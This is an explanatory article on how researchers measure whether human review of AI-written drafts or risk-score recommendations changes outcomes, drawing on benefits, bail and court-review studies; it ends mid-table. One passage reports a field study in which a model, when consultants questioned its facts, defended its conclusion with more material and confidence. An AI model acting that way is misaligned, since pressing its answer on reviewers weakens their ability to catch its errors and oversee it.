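# Measuring whether human review changes the outcome when AI writes the draft

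## What does it mean for human review to change an outcome?

Many organisations now let a generative AI model, which produces text or code on request, write the first version of a document that a person then checks and signs. For example, a model reads a claimant's file and writes a letter telling her whether she will receive unemployment benefit, and why. An official reads the letter, changes whatever seems wrong and sends it under his own name. We call the model's version the AI draft and the official the reviewer. The reviewer may accept, edit or reject the draft, and he is responsible for what goes out.

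FedScoop's *AI can help government work better*, a commentary on benefits agencies, describes software that drafts plain-language notices for staff to review and send. Nevada's employment agency planned to use AI closer to the decision itself, with a Google-run tool for unemployment appeals. Officials told AP (2026) that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, while the process without AI takes from ten minutes to several hours. The agency's director said that human review had to accompany everything it did. Human review is the safeguard that people propose most often for AI in high-stakes work, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026). It matters because an eligibility mistake that nobody catches could deprive people of essential benefits, as Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) pointed out.

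Suppose the official corrects a sentence and the claimant gets her money. To know whether the correction made the difference, we would have to know what would have happened to her if the draft had gone out as the model wrote it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, the outcome of the same case under a different procedure, because the claimant receives only one letter. Researchers can instead compare groups of cases and estimate an average effect, and the cleanest way to do this is to assign cases to procedures at random.

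If an agency will not allow random assignment, researchers can sometimes instead use variation they did not create, such as a staggered rollout, a cut-off or a ban. A study that does this is called a quasi-experiment. For example, an agency might switch on the drafting tool in its northern offices in March and in its southern offices in June, because the technicians could not be in both places at once. Researchers could then compare the two regions over the three months when only the northern offices had the tool.

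### Three versions of one letter

Any claim about review involves at least two versions of the letter, and it helps to give all the candidates names:

- **A** is the AI draft, exactly as the model wrote it.
- **H** is the letter the official would have written alone.
- **F** is the reviewed version, the one that goes out.

Let Y stand for the outcome. In the simplest case Y is 1 if the letter is wrong about what the claimant is owed and 0 if it is right. Y(A) is then the outcome had the agency sent the draft untouched, and Y(H) and Y(F) follow the same pattern. Two averages over many letters matter:

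review effect = average of Y(F) − Y(A)

assistance effect = average of Y(F) − Y(H)

An agency that already has the tool needs the review effect to judge whether its reviewers are worth their cost. The assistance effect is the one to use when an agency has officials and is deciding whether to buy the tool. Y counts errors here, so a negative value of either effect means fewer errors.

The following figures are invented. Of 1,000 letters, 120 are wrong if officials write them alone, 100 if the AI drafts go out unreviewed, and 90 after review. In the other two rows, the officials and drafts are the same, and only what the reviewers do differs.

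| Invented case, wrong letters per 1,000 | H | A | F | Assistance effect | Review effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers correct some drafts | 120 | 100 | 90 | 30 fewer errors | 10 fewer errors |
| Reviewers approve everything | 120 | 100 | 100 | 20 fewer errors | zero |
| Reviewers spoil more drafts than they mend | 120 | 100 | 110 | 10 fewer errors | 10 more errors |

In each row of the table, the assistance effect equals the review effect plus the average of Y(A) − Y(H), which is the advantage of the raw draft over the unaided official. In the first row, 20 of the 30 avoided errors come from the draft and 10 from the review. When officials approve everything, F is the same text as A, so the review effect is zero, but the draft still avoids 20 errors. A study that compares AI-assisted with unassisted letters would therefore find a benefit in all three rows, even where review changes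 nothing or makes the letters worse.

Reviewers could plausibly approve everything. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. An agency in that position could keep asking for signatures and still truthfully report fewer errors than before it had the tool.

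Most experiments measure the assistance effect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the results came with a test of the AI working alone, which is needed to tell what the person added. In those 171, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. This only approximates a review effect, because the baseline is sometimes the person rather than the AI, and because the experiments that tested the AI alone may be unusual.

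*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review by the same team, includes an experiment in which AI assistance made people more accurate, but giving people the final say made the result less accurate than the AI alone. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. Assisted people therefore scored 14 percentage points higher than people alone and 4 points lower than the AI alone. On a bird-identification task with an equally accurate AI, people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%, which was 17 points higher than the AI alone. Participants in these tasks chose from a short list rather than editing a draft, but the results show that the sign of one effect does not predict the sign of the other.

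### Random assignment and selection bias

Random assignment works because a coin flip is unrelated to anything about the case. If a coin flip determines whether the official sees an AI draft for each claim, the claims with and without drafts will be alike on average in difficulty, the claimant's circumstances and everything else, including things not recorded in any file. Any difference in errors between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, must then come from the draft. Randomly choosing which drafts go out unreviewed would measure the review effect in the same way, though few agencies would agree to do this with live cases.

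When letters aren't assigned by coin toss, the piles usually differ. Suppose half of the invented office's letters are simple and half are hard. Officials working alone get 30 of the 500 simple letters wrong and 90 of the 500 hard ones, for the same total of 120 as before. Now suppose they get a tool that has no effect, and they use it only for the simple letters. The agency's error rate will be 6% with AI and 18% without. The whole gap comes from which letters the officials chose to use the tool on. This is selection bias, which means the groups already differed before the procedure was applied.

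In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a trial with Colorado's labor department on the questionnaires that officials send to claimants and employers before deciding a claim. Eight officials worked through a sample of 200 old claims. Each official was randomly assigned to start with or without the AI tool, then switched conditions each week. Six raters from the department's quality-assurance team and senior management compared the questionnaires in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

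The raters clearly preferred questionnaires that an official had produced with the tool to questionnaires from the model alone (p < 0.001, 202 comparisons), so the review effect on text quality was positive. But they showed no reliable preference between assisted and unassisted work (p = 0.37, 750 comparisons). This is the reverse of the invented office, because the officials improved the drafts but the agency got no detectable benefit from having them. Measuring only the assistance effect would have missed the officials' improvements.

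The officials also picked topics and could write instructions before the model produced its questions, so part of what looks like review may be steering. The department used a small open model because the claims data could not leave its own systems. A stronger model might leave officials less to improve.

Comparing AI drafts with the historical record can be misleading. Magesh and colleagues also had the questionnaires that the department sent when the claims first came in. Raters preferred the model's unedited version in 54% of 90 comparisons and the old questionnaire in 31%, a statistically weak result (p = 0.1). In a check that most agencies never run, raters also preferred what the trial's eight officials had written *without* AI to the old questionnaires, by 56% to 26%. These officials may have been more expert than the average official who handled the old claims, which would be selection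 bias. They also had no backlog and knew they were in a trial, and either fact could distort a before-and-after comparison just as badly.

### Text, decision and consequence

The Colorado raters judged questionnaires but did not find out whether anyone's claim came out differently, and Magesh and colleagues leave appeal rates and the time to a decision for later work. This gap is common, and it matters because review can change three different things. In the case of the benefits letter, a reviewer may change the text, for instance by replacing a stiff paragraph with a clear one. He may change the decision from refusal to award. The review may also change what happens to the claimant, such as whether she is paid, pays her rent, or appeals in time.

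Review can change a draft's wording, the decision, or what happens to the claimant, and these changes don't always occur together. Most edits to wording don't change the decision. A changed decision may not help the claimant if the money arrives after she has been evicted. A small edit can also matter a great deal without changing the decision. If the draft refuses a claim and gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, a reviewer who corrects the date preserves the claimant's chance to contest the refusal.

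A quasi-experiment much like the staggered rollout in the invented agency shows how much text can change without changing its consequences. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to a tool that drafts a petition from a short description, eleven weeks before Australian users got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) measured how petitions changed in the three countries and subtracted the change in Australia over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, isolates the tool's effect only if petitions in all four countries would otherwise have changed in parallel, as they had before the launch.

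Corpus and colleagues found that access to the tool added about 54 words to a median petition of 110 words. Independent raters found the petitions written with access better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that drew at least one comment within thirty days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or some harm, and hard to reconcile with a sizable gain. If the study had measured only the text, the tool would have looked like a success. The study compared these petitions with ones written without the tool, so it tested the effect of AI assistance. It did not test the effect of human review, because it had no group of petitions that were posted exactly as the model drafted them.

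### Why a log of approvals cannot show an effect

Agencies that want to demonstrate oversight usually use the log they already have of what reviewers approved, edited and rejected. Suppose the log for 1,000 letters shows that reviewers approved 940 without changes and edited 60.

For the 940 letters, F and A are the same text, so the review effect is zero, apart from any delay the review caused. This is true whether the official read each draft closely and found no fault or never opened it. Any other effect of the review must come from the remaining 60 letters. The log holds the draft and final version of each, but it doesn't record what would have happened to the claimants if the drafts had been sent. It would look the same whether the 60 edits removed ten errors on balance or added ten, so it can't be used to distinguish the first row of the table from the third. The log contains nothing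 about the assistance effect, because H, the letter the official would have written alone, was never on the system.

High agreement is also poor evidence that the AI determines the outcome. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a Wisconsin judge who had to choose between cash bail and release without a deposit. An algorithm produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge was shown it only in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where it was shown. A reader with only a log of those cases might well infer that the algorithm was driving the decisions. But the decision also matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not see it. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, and it did not improve the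 judge's rate of misclassified cases.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that a system is more autonomous in practice than its written policy states if approvals are a formality. It asks for further evidence, such as the time each approval took, the rates of editing and rejection, and checks on a sample of reviews. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) asks for similar figures but adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, so someone also has to read the cases. Such records are worth keeping, since an approval four seconds after a three-page letter appeared is strong evidence that nobody read it, and an approval after ten minutes is some evidence that somebody did. However, timing data cannot show whether the review helped the claimant, because that depends on Y(A), which the data do not include.

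## How do studies of risk scores isolate the effect of human judgement?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before the trial and whether they must first deposit money with the court. The decision often takes only a few minutes. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which uses facts such as past convictions to predict whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Some also recommend a decision based on the score, such as release without a deposit, but the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

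A judge with a risk score is in much the same position as an official with an AI draft, since both have the final say over a machine's proposal. To separate the judge's contribution from the score's, researchers look for similar cases that were treated differently for arbitrary procedural reasons. In Wisconsin, how a case was treated depended on whether its number was odd or even. In Kentucky, it depended on whether the score was just above or just below a cutoff, and in a large mid-Atlantic city, it depended on which judge got the case.

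### Showing the score in some cases and withholding it in others

The Wisconsin judge whom Ben-Michael and colleagues studied was part of a trial in Dane County, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a person's age and criminal history but not race or gender. It rates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula combines these ratings with other information and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return.

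A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Court staff computed the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group, because only the clerk knew which number came next. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the arrested person's job, family and time in the area.

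The court assigned cases this way for about 30 months from mid-2017. The published results cover only each person's first case in the first 12 months, which leaves 1,891 people. The judge chose a signature bond for 705 of the 943 people whose score the court withheld, and for 705 of the 948 whose score it showed.

These totals are almost identical, even though the judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it. The score therefore seems to have changed which people the judge released while leaving the number about the same. Whether that was an improvement depends on how many mistakes the judge made in each group, and the court's records show only some of those mistakes.

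Researchers can see a judge's mistake when the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when the judge sets cash bail for someone who would not have committed one. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes researchers can see. The table illustrates this problem for new crimes, using the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

| Judge's decision and what followed | Score withheld (943 people) | Score shown (948 people) |
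|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, so nobody knows what would have happened under a signature bond | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to measure the change in unnecessary bail without ever seeing which bail orders were unnecessary. Let C be the share of people who got a signature bond and committed no new crime. Let U be the share who got cash bail but would have committed no new crime under a signature bond. C is in the records and U is not. Together they make up everyone who would have stayed out of trouble if released, and because the case number is as good as random, that total should be the same in both groups:

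C(shown) + U(shown) = C(withheld) + U(withheld)

Rearranging gives:

U(shown) − U(withheld) = C(withheld) − C(shown)

The records contain every quantity on the right-hand side. C rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary bail must have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. The visible mistakes in the first row fell by about 1.1 points, so there were roughly 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 people in the group where the judge saw the score. However, the standard error is about 3.7 points by a rough calculation, so chance could easily produce a gap this large. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for case characteristics, also found no significant change. The method gives only the difference between the groups, not the judge's total error rate in either one.

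The key assumption is that the score affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told people that a formula had rated them dangerous and they behaved differently as a result. It would also fail if the judge ordered closer monitoring because of the score, since the analysis records only the choice between signature and cash. The judge could also learn from the even-numbered cases how the formula tends to rate people and apply that to the odd-numbered ones, which would shrink the measured effect. Imai and colleagues present evidence against carry-over from one case to the next, though gradual learning over months might be harder to detect.

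Imai and colleagues also asked which people the judge treated differently because of the score. They divided people into those who would commit no crime whatever the judge did, those who would commit one only if released, and those who would commit one regardless. A useful score should make the judge more lenient with the first group and stricter with the second.

Nobody can see which group a person belongs to. If stricter decisions never make a crime more likely, the trial shows the direction of the effect in each group. To estimate its size, the researchers also had to assume that their data contained everything the judge knew that could predict behaviour. This is doubtful, since the data didn't include what the lawyers said about jobs and families. The researchers tested how far their results depended on this assumption. They found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more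 lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with high-risk men.

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid that assumption by considering only what a person would do under a signature bond. But their method then counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended under one, even if bail didn't stop them. Cash bail often doesn't stop people from offending, because they can pay and leave. Of the 238 people who got cash bail without the judge seeing a score, 53 committed a new crime.

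### Comparing the judge with an algorithm that never decided

The trial as described so far measures an assistance effect, the difference between a judge with the score and a judge without it. To measure a review effect, researchers need to know what would have happened if the recommendation had taken effect automatically, which Dane County never allowed. But staff computed the recommendation for every case, and Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this is enough to bound the review effect.

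The 943 cases without a printout show how this works:

- In 659 cases the judge and the formula chose the same thing. They were right or wrong together, so these cases can't favour either of them, even where the outcome is missing.
- In 195 cases the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. The records show whether the person committed a new crime, so researchers know who was right.
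- In 89 cases the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail. Nobody knows who was right.

Only the 89 cases leave the comparison uncertain. Researchers can suppose first that none of these people would have offended, which makes the judge wrong every time, and then that all of them would have, which makes the formula wrong every time. The true difference in error rates lies between the two results. Since 89 is 9.4% of the cases, the missing outcomes can move the comparison by at most 9.4 percentage points in either direction. The range is narrower in the other half of the trial, where the judge had the printout and released more of the people recommended for release, so fewer of the relevant outcomes are missing.

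The formula was harsher than the judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that letting it decide would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail. They found no significant difference between the formula and the judge in the share of people released who went on to commit a crime. The results were similar whether or not the judge had seen the score, so the score didn't measurably help the judge.

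Which system is better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a crime by someone the judge released. Ben-Michael and colleagues weighted an unnecessary bail order at 0.01 to 100 times as much as a missed crime. The judge alone did better than the formula when that weight was at least 1.78. At lower weights the data were inconclusive, and the formula did not do better at any weight tested.

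The same reasoning works for any algorithm that can produce a recommendation for each old case, including one that did not exist at the time of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore tried a language model, Llama3, as the algorithm that decides alone. They gave it the facts that go into the Public Safety Assessment and asked it to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail and then explain its answer. They set it up so that the same prompt always produced the same answer.

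Llama3's answers would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions, both overall and in every subgroup. The differences in missed crimes were mostly not significant. I would not conclude much about language models in general from this, because newer models have long since surpassed Llama3 and the study used only one prompt. The model also had less information than the judge, who could read the police account and listen to the lawyers. The comparison used only Llama3's 0 or 1 answer, so it did not test whether the explanation would have persuaded anyone.

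### Comparing cases on either side of a line

Randomising whether a judge receives both the prediction and the recommendation measures their combined effect. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the effect of the recommendation alone. A prediction is a claim about what someone is likely to do, while a recommendation also includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so a court could attach quite different recommendations to the same prediction.

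The study covers bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Judges already had access to a rating of low, moderate or high risk for each case. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail, but only for cases rated low or moderate. The rating comes from a point score, so there is an exact cutoff between moderate and high.

People just below and just above the cutoff have nearly the same risk, so if judges treat them very differently, the difference in risk is unlikely to be the reason. Comparing outcomes on either side of a cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design. A simple version of this design would not work in Kentucky, because the rating changes from "moderate" to "high" at the same cutoff as the recommendation, and the word "high" alone could make a judge stricter.

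But the rating also changed at the same line before June 2011, when there was no recommendation. Albright could therefore measure the gap in judges' decisions at that line before and after the policy began, and subtract the first gap from the second, a method called differences-in-discontinuities. The figures below are invented.

| Invented share of cases without money bail | Just below the line (moderate) | Just above the line (high) | Gap |
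|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| After the policy | 57% | 36% | 21 points |

The 6-point gap in the first row comes from the rating and anything else that already differed at the line. If those influences stayed the same, the recommendation accounts for the other 15 points. The rise from 34% to 36% just above the line represents whatever made judges more lenient in general, which the subtraction also removes.

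Albright found that the policy increased lenient decisions by around 40% for cases near the line. This is a relative increase, for example from 40% to 56%. A broader comparison of all low- and moderate-risk cases with all high-risk cases gave an increase of 50%.

Albright doesn't attribute the whole increase to the recommendation, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk rating. Some of the increase might have come from judges who ignored the rating before June 2011 and started looking at it afterwards.

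The line between low and moderate risk can be used to check how often judges used the ratings before the policy. The rating changes there but the recommendation doesn't, so any jump in judges' decisions at that line reflects their use of the rating. Albright compared the jump before and after the policy and estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 30% and 40% for cases near the line.

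A second check uses people who face minor charges and have no risk factors, such as past convictions or missed court dates. A judge hardly needs a rating to see that they are low-risk. If the policy worked only by drawing attention to the rating, it should have made little difference to decisions about them. The share of lenient decisions in this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

The design assumes that nothing else changed in June 2011 that affected cases just below the line differently from cases just above it. Albright chose a period when the method of calculating the score stayed the same, which rules out one such change. The estimate could still be biased if officials began lowering scores to get people a lenient recommendation, which they would have had no reason to do before the policy. The main estimate also applies only to cases near the line, and judges might give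 a recommendation more or less weight when the risk is obvious.

This study largely avoids the selective labels problem because its outcome is the judge's decision, which the court records in every case. Using that outcome also means the study can't show whether the more lenient decisions were better. Albright suggests that judges followed the recommendation partly because, if a released person commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. That would explain why a recommendation can change decisions without giving the judge new information about the defendant.

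### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines whether judges improve on a recommendation when they reject it, using data from a mid-Atlantic city that was an early adopter of pretrial risk scores. Release rates fell sharply at the point where the recommendation switched from release to detention, so the judges were paying attention to it. But they often overrode it, for people with low scores as well as high ones.

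An override is valuable if the judge noticed something the algorithm missed. To test this, researchers have to compare each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved with the same defendants. The comparison should hold the release rate fixed. Releasing more people usually leads to more misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests), so it would be unfair to compare a lenient judge with a strict algorithm.

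Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants. The algorithm would also release 800, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. Suppose 500 defendants have low scores, 300 have middling scores and 200 have high scores. If the court released everyone, 10% of the low group, 20% of the middle group and 40% of the high group would commit misconduct. The algorithm releases everyone in the low and middle groups, so 50 + 60 = 110 people commit misconduct.

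Suppose the judge releases everyone with a low score, but detains 100 people from the middle group and releases 100 from the high group instead. If the judge picked both sets of 100 by lottery, we would expect 50 + 40 + 40 = 130 people to commit misconduct. If 120 do, the judge has some ability to pick the right exceptions but would still do better to follow the algorithm. The judge has improved on the algorithm only if fewer than 110 do.

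Court records contain the judge's count but not the algorithm's, because the algorithm's count includes people whom it would have released and the judge detained. This is the selective labels problem again, and here the variation between judges helps to solve it.

Courts often assign cases to judges without regard to the defendant, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, and offices that pass AI drafts to reviewers in rotation create the same kind of variation. Some judges release many more people than others. Suppose that among defendants with middling scores, judges who release 70% see misconduct in 14% of those they release, judges who release 80% see it in 16%, and judges who release 90% see it in 18%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 20%, the misconduct rate needed for the middle group in the example above.

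The calculation requires only an average for each score, because the algorithm treats everyone with the same score alike. Researchers don't have to work out what any particular detained person would have done if released.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. An average across all the judges would have hidden their better results.

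The design works only if the assignment of judges is as good as random and judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release or detain. No judge releases everyone, so the last part of the line is extrapolated from judges who release most people. The judges in this city had noticeably different misconduct rates even at the same release rate, which means they differed in skill. If the most lenient judges were also the most skilled, the line would end too low and the algorithm would look safer than it is. Angelova and colleagues offer support for their extrapolation, but it remains an assumption that wasn't required in the Wisconsin trial.

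The Wisconsin judge did better than the formula, while most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse. I think much of this difference could come from how the studies make the comparison. In Wisconsin, the formula recommended cash bail for 36% of the people whose score the judge didn't see, while the judge imposed it on 25%, and the extra cash bail counted against the formula. The mid-Atlantic study removes that disadvantage by comparing at the same release rate. The two places also used different algorithms. Dane County's results come from only one judge, who could have been like the 10% of mid-Atlantic judges who did better than the algorithm.

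### What each design takes from the score

The three designs use properties that a risk score has and that a letter or memo written by a generative model may lack.

| Property of the score | Random provision (Dane County) | Cut-off (Kentucky) | Assignment of judges (mid-Atlantic city) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordered variable | Not needed to compare the two groups | Essential, because it places cases just below or just above the line | Ranks defendants, so researchers can work out whom the algorithm would release at each judge's release rate |
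| A few possible recommendations | Cash bail or signature bond, so researchers can define and count mistakes | Lenient recommendation or none, with one switch at the line | Release or detain, so each decision either follows the algorithm or overrides it |
| A fixed algorithm | The same facts always produce the same recommendation | The scoring method stayed the same when the policy began | People with the same score get the same treatment, so an average for each score is enough |
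| A visible override | Separates the cases where judge and formula disagree from those where they are right or wrong together | Shows up as money bail despite a lenient recommendation | The thing the study sets out to evaluate |
| A recommendation known even when hidden | Staff compute it for every case, so researchers can compare the judge with the formula acting alone | The score shows which earlier cases would have received the lenient recommendation | The score shows what the algorithm would have done with people the judge treated differently |

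## Which parts of these designs still work when AI writes the recommendation?

Random assignment can decide who gets an AI draft just as well as it can decide who gets a risk score, but the agency then has to define exactly what people were given. In Dane County, court staff gave the judge or withheld a printout with a few risk ratings and a recommendation that could take only two values. An AI draft is a whole letter that the official reads, changes and sends. The Kentucky and mid-Atlantic designs also need a score, which a letter doesn't have.

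### A letter has no cutoff

Albright compared bail cases that scored just below a cutoff with cases that scored just above it. Drafted letters can't be compared this way because they don't fall on a single scale. For example, one draft may refuse a claim because the claimant resigned, and another because the claimant missed a deadline.

An agency could still use a cutoff to decide which drafts get reviewed. Suppose it asks the model to rate its confidence in each letter from 0 to 100 and sends letters rated 90 or more without review. Researchers could compare claimants whose letters fell just on either side of 90 to learn the rule's effect near the cutoff. They would have to watch for staff who rerun the model until a letter gets a 90 so they don't have to wait for a reviewer.

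Draft letters also lack the ranking that the mid-Atlantic study took from its scores. An office that assigns drafts to reviewers in rotation can still compare how often each reviewer's letters are upheld on appeal, but without a ranking it can't work out how the model would have done if it had made awards at the same rate as each reviewer. Reviewers also affect claimants through wording and delay, which violates the study's assumption that judges matter only through their decisions.

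Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume, in their Wisconsin study, that the recommendation affects the person in the case only through the judge's decision, because that person doesn't know whether the judge saw it. But when a model drafts a claimant's letter, the wording can affect her even if she doesn't know a model wrote it. A badly explained refusal could make her miss her chance to appeal, even if the official would have refused the claim without the tool. The assumption holds if "decision" means the entire final letter, but then there are far too many possible decisions to sort into a table, as one can with releases and cash bail.

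### One claim can produce many drafts

Unlike the formulas behind risk scores, language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same claim can produce a careful letter one time and a careless one the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided this in their Llama3 test by fixing the model's settings, but few office tools do the same.

Return to the invented office, where officials working alone get 12% of letters wrong. Suppose 80% of the AI drafts are sound and 20% misstate a fact. After review, 5% of letters are wrong if the draft was sound and 25% are wrong if it misstated a fact. The error rate with the tool is then:

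0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

The tool saves 3 errors per 100 letters. Now a technician rewrites the standard instructions to make the letters shorter, and the share of drafts with a misstatement rises to 40%. The reviewers are exactly as good as before:

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%

The tool now adds one error per 100 letters. A randomised trial would correctly estimate the effect in both periods, but for a different mix of drafts each time. "Shown an AI draft" is therefore a vague description of the treatment unless the researchers save every draft, along with the instructions and model version that produced it. They could then try to find out which features of a draft cause the harm, using statistical methods designed for studies where the treatment is a text.

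An update to the model in the middle of a study can change the mix in the same way. If the agency randomises claims within each week, the comparison remains fair, but the result combines data from the old and new models. A staggered rollout is more fragile because different regions may receive different tools, for example if the northern offices start in March with one model and the southern offices start in June with its successor.

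*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) deals with this by varying the model version. Participants divide a pension among eleven products, see an AI recommendation and may then revise their choice. Each is randomly assigned one of two versions of GPT, and either the recommended percentages alone or the same percentages with a paragraph of reasons. The design can therefore separate the effect of a new model from the effect of its prose. This works because the researchers can add or remove the paragraph without changing the percentages. They couldn't do the same with a letter, because its prose and its recommendation are the same text.

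### The reviewer may have helped to write the draft

Court staff could compute a risk score without the judge's help, whereas the Colorado officials could steer the model before it wrote anything. Such steering makes the review effect ambiguous. Let A be the draft that the model writes from the official's own instructions, and let S be the draft it would have written from standard ones. If Y counts errors as before, then:

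Y(F) − Y(S) = [Y(F) − Y(A)] + [Y(A) − Y(S)]

The first bracket is what he achieved by editing, and the second is what he achieved by instructing the model well. A study that compares the final letter only with A attributes the effect of his instructions to the AI, so an official who writes excellent instructions and then has nothing to correct would appear to contribute nothing. To measure both parts, the agency also has to run the model on standard instructions and keep the result. The assistance effect doesn't have this problem because it compares only F with H.

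Some tools also let the reviewer challenge the model's answers. State of AI summarises a field study by Randazzo, Joshi, Kellogg and colleagues of more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When a consultant checked the model's facts or pointed out an inconsistency, the model tended to defend its conclusion with more material and more confidence. If that is typical, suspicious reviewers read more persuasive text than trusting ones do. Researchers can randomise access to such a tool, but they can't treat the text each reviewer saw as randomly assigned, because it depends partly on how the reviewer questioned the model.

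### A draft changes what the reviewer looks for

Suppose the AI draft denies a claimant benefits because she resigned. The official looks for a resignation email, finds one and signs. Without the draft, he would have started with the file and might have noticed that her employer had halved her hours before she resigned. The draft not only suggested a decision but also changed which evidence he read.

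*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns about this shift from assessing evidence to confirming a conclusion, and that unsupported reasons can look authoritative. A randomised trial remains valid despite both problems, because it measures what happens to the letters, however the official reached his decision. But his agreement with the draft becomes harder to interpret, since he may agree only because he read the evidence it pointed to. Asking him afterwards what he would have written alone won't help much, because he has already read the draft. Researchers need officials who never saw a draft, or a judgement that the official recorded before seeing one.

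The same review recommends comparing at least four conditions: a person alone, a person with only an AI prediction, a person with a prediction and a rationale linked to evidence, and a system that can decline to answer or ask for more information. Two recent experiments cover different conditions from this list, and both work largely because they reduce the AI's text to a few answers that researchers can mark.

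### A court tool that answers in ticks

If someone in the United States doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the company suing can ask the court for a default judgment, a win without a contest. Defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's own check is often the only one. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before the court granted the judgment.

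The team, based mainly at Stanford, built a tool called the Default Assistant to find such defects. It covers seven requirements, such as whether the company sued in time and whether it can prove it owns the debt. The tool splits each requirement into smaller questions and retrieves the relevant pages from the file. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts quotations, and the software checks that each one appears in the file. The model then labels each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes a short explanation with links to the quotations.

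To test the Default Assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to work with or without it, in separate rooms. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 randomly chosen cases. If time ran out, the website saved the answers and marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. For the answer key, three law student research assistants had independently examined each case, and the majority decided the answer.

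The published comparison uses 204 case reviews in each condition, about half of what 66 people reviewing 12 cases each would produce in total. Each review covers seven requirements, which makes 1,428 answers per condition. The paper reports accuracy as percentages that are precise enough to work out the number of wrong answers. "Tool alone" in the table below means the Default Assistant's recommendations before any student reviewed them.

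| Requirement (204 answers each) | Student alone | Tool alone | Student with tool | Assistance effect | Review effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 45 wrong | 27 wrong | 24 wrong | 21 fewer | 3 fewer |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 29 | 12 | 11 | 18 fewer | 1 fewer |
| Debtor's address | 31 | 23 | 16 | 15 fewer | 7 fewer |
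| Who has owned the debt | 25 | 17 | 14 | 11 fewer | 3 fewer |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 fewer | 4 fewer |
| Sworn declaration | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 fewer | 2 fewer |
| Request matches the original complaint | 20 | 14 | 19 | 1 fewer | 5 more |
| **All seven (1,428 answers)** | **167** | **106** | **91** | **76 fewer** | **15 fewer** |

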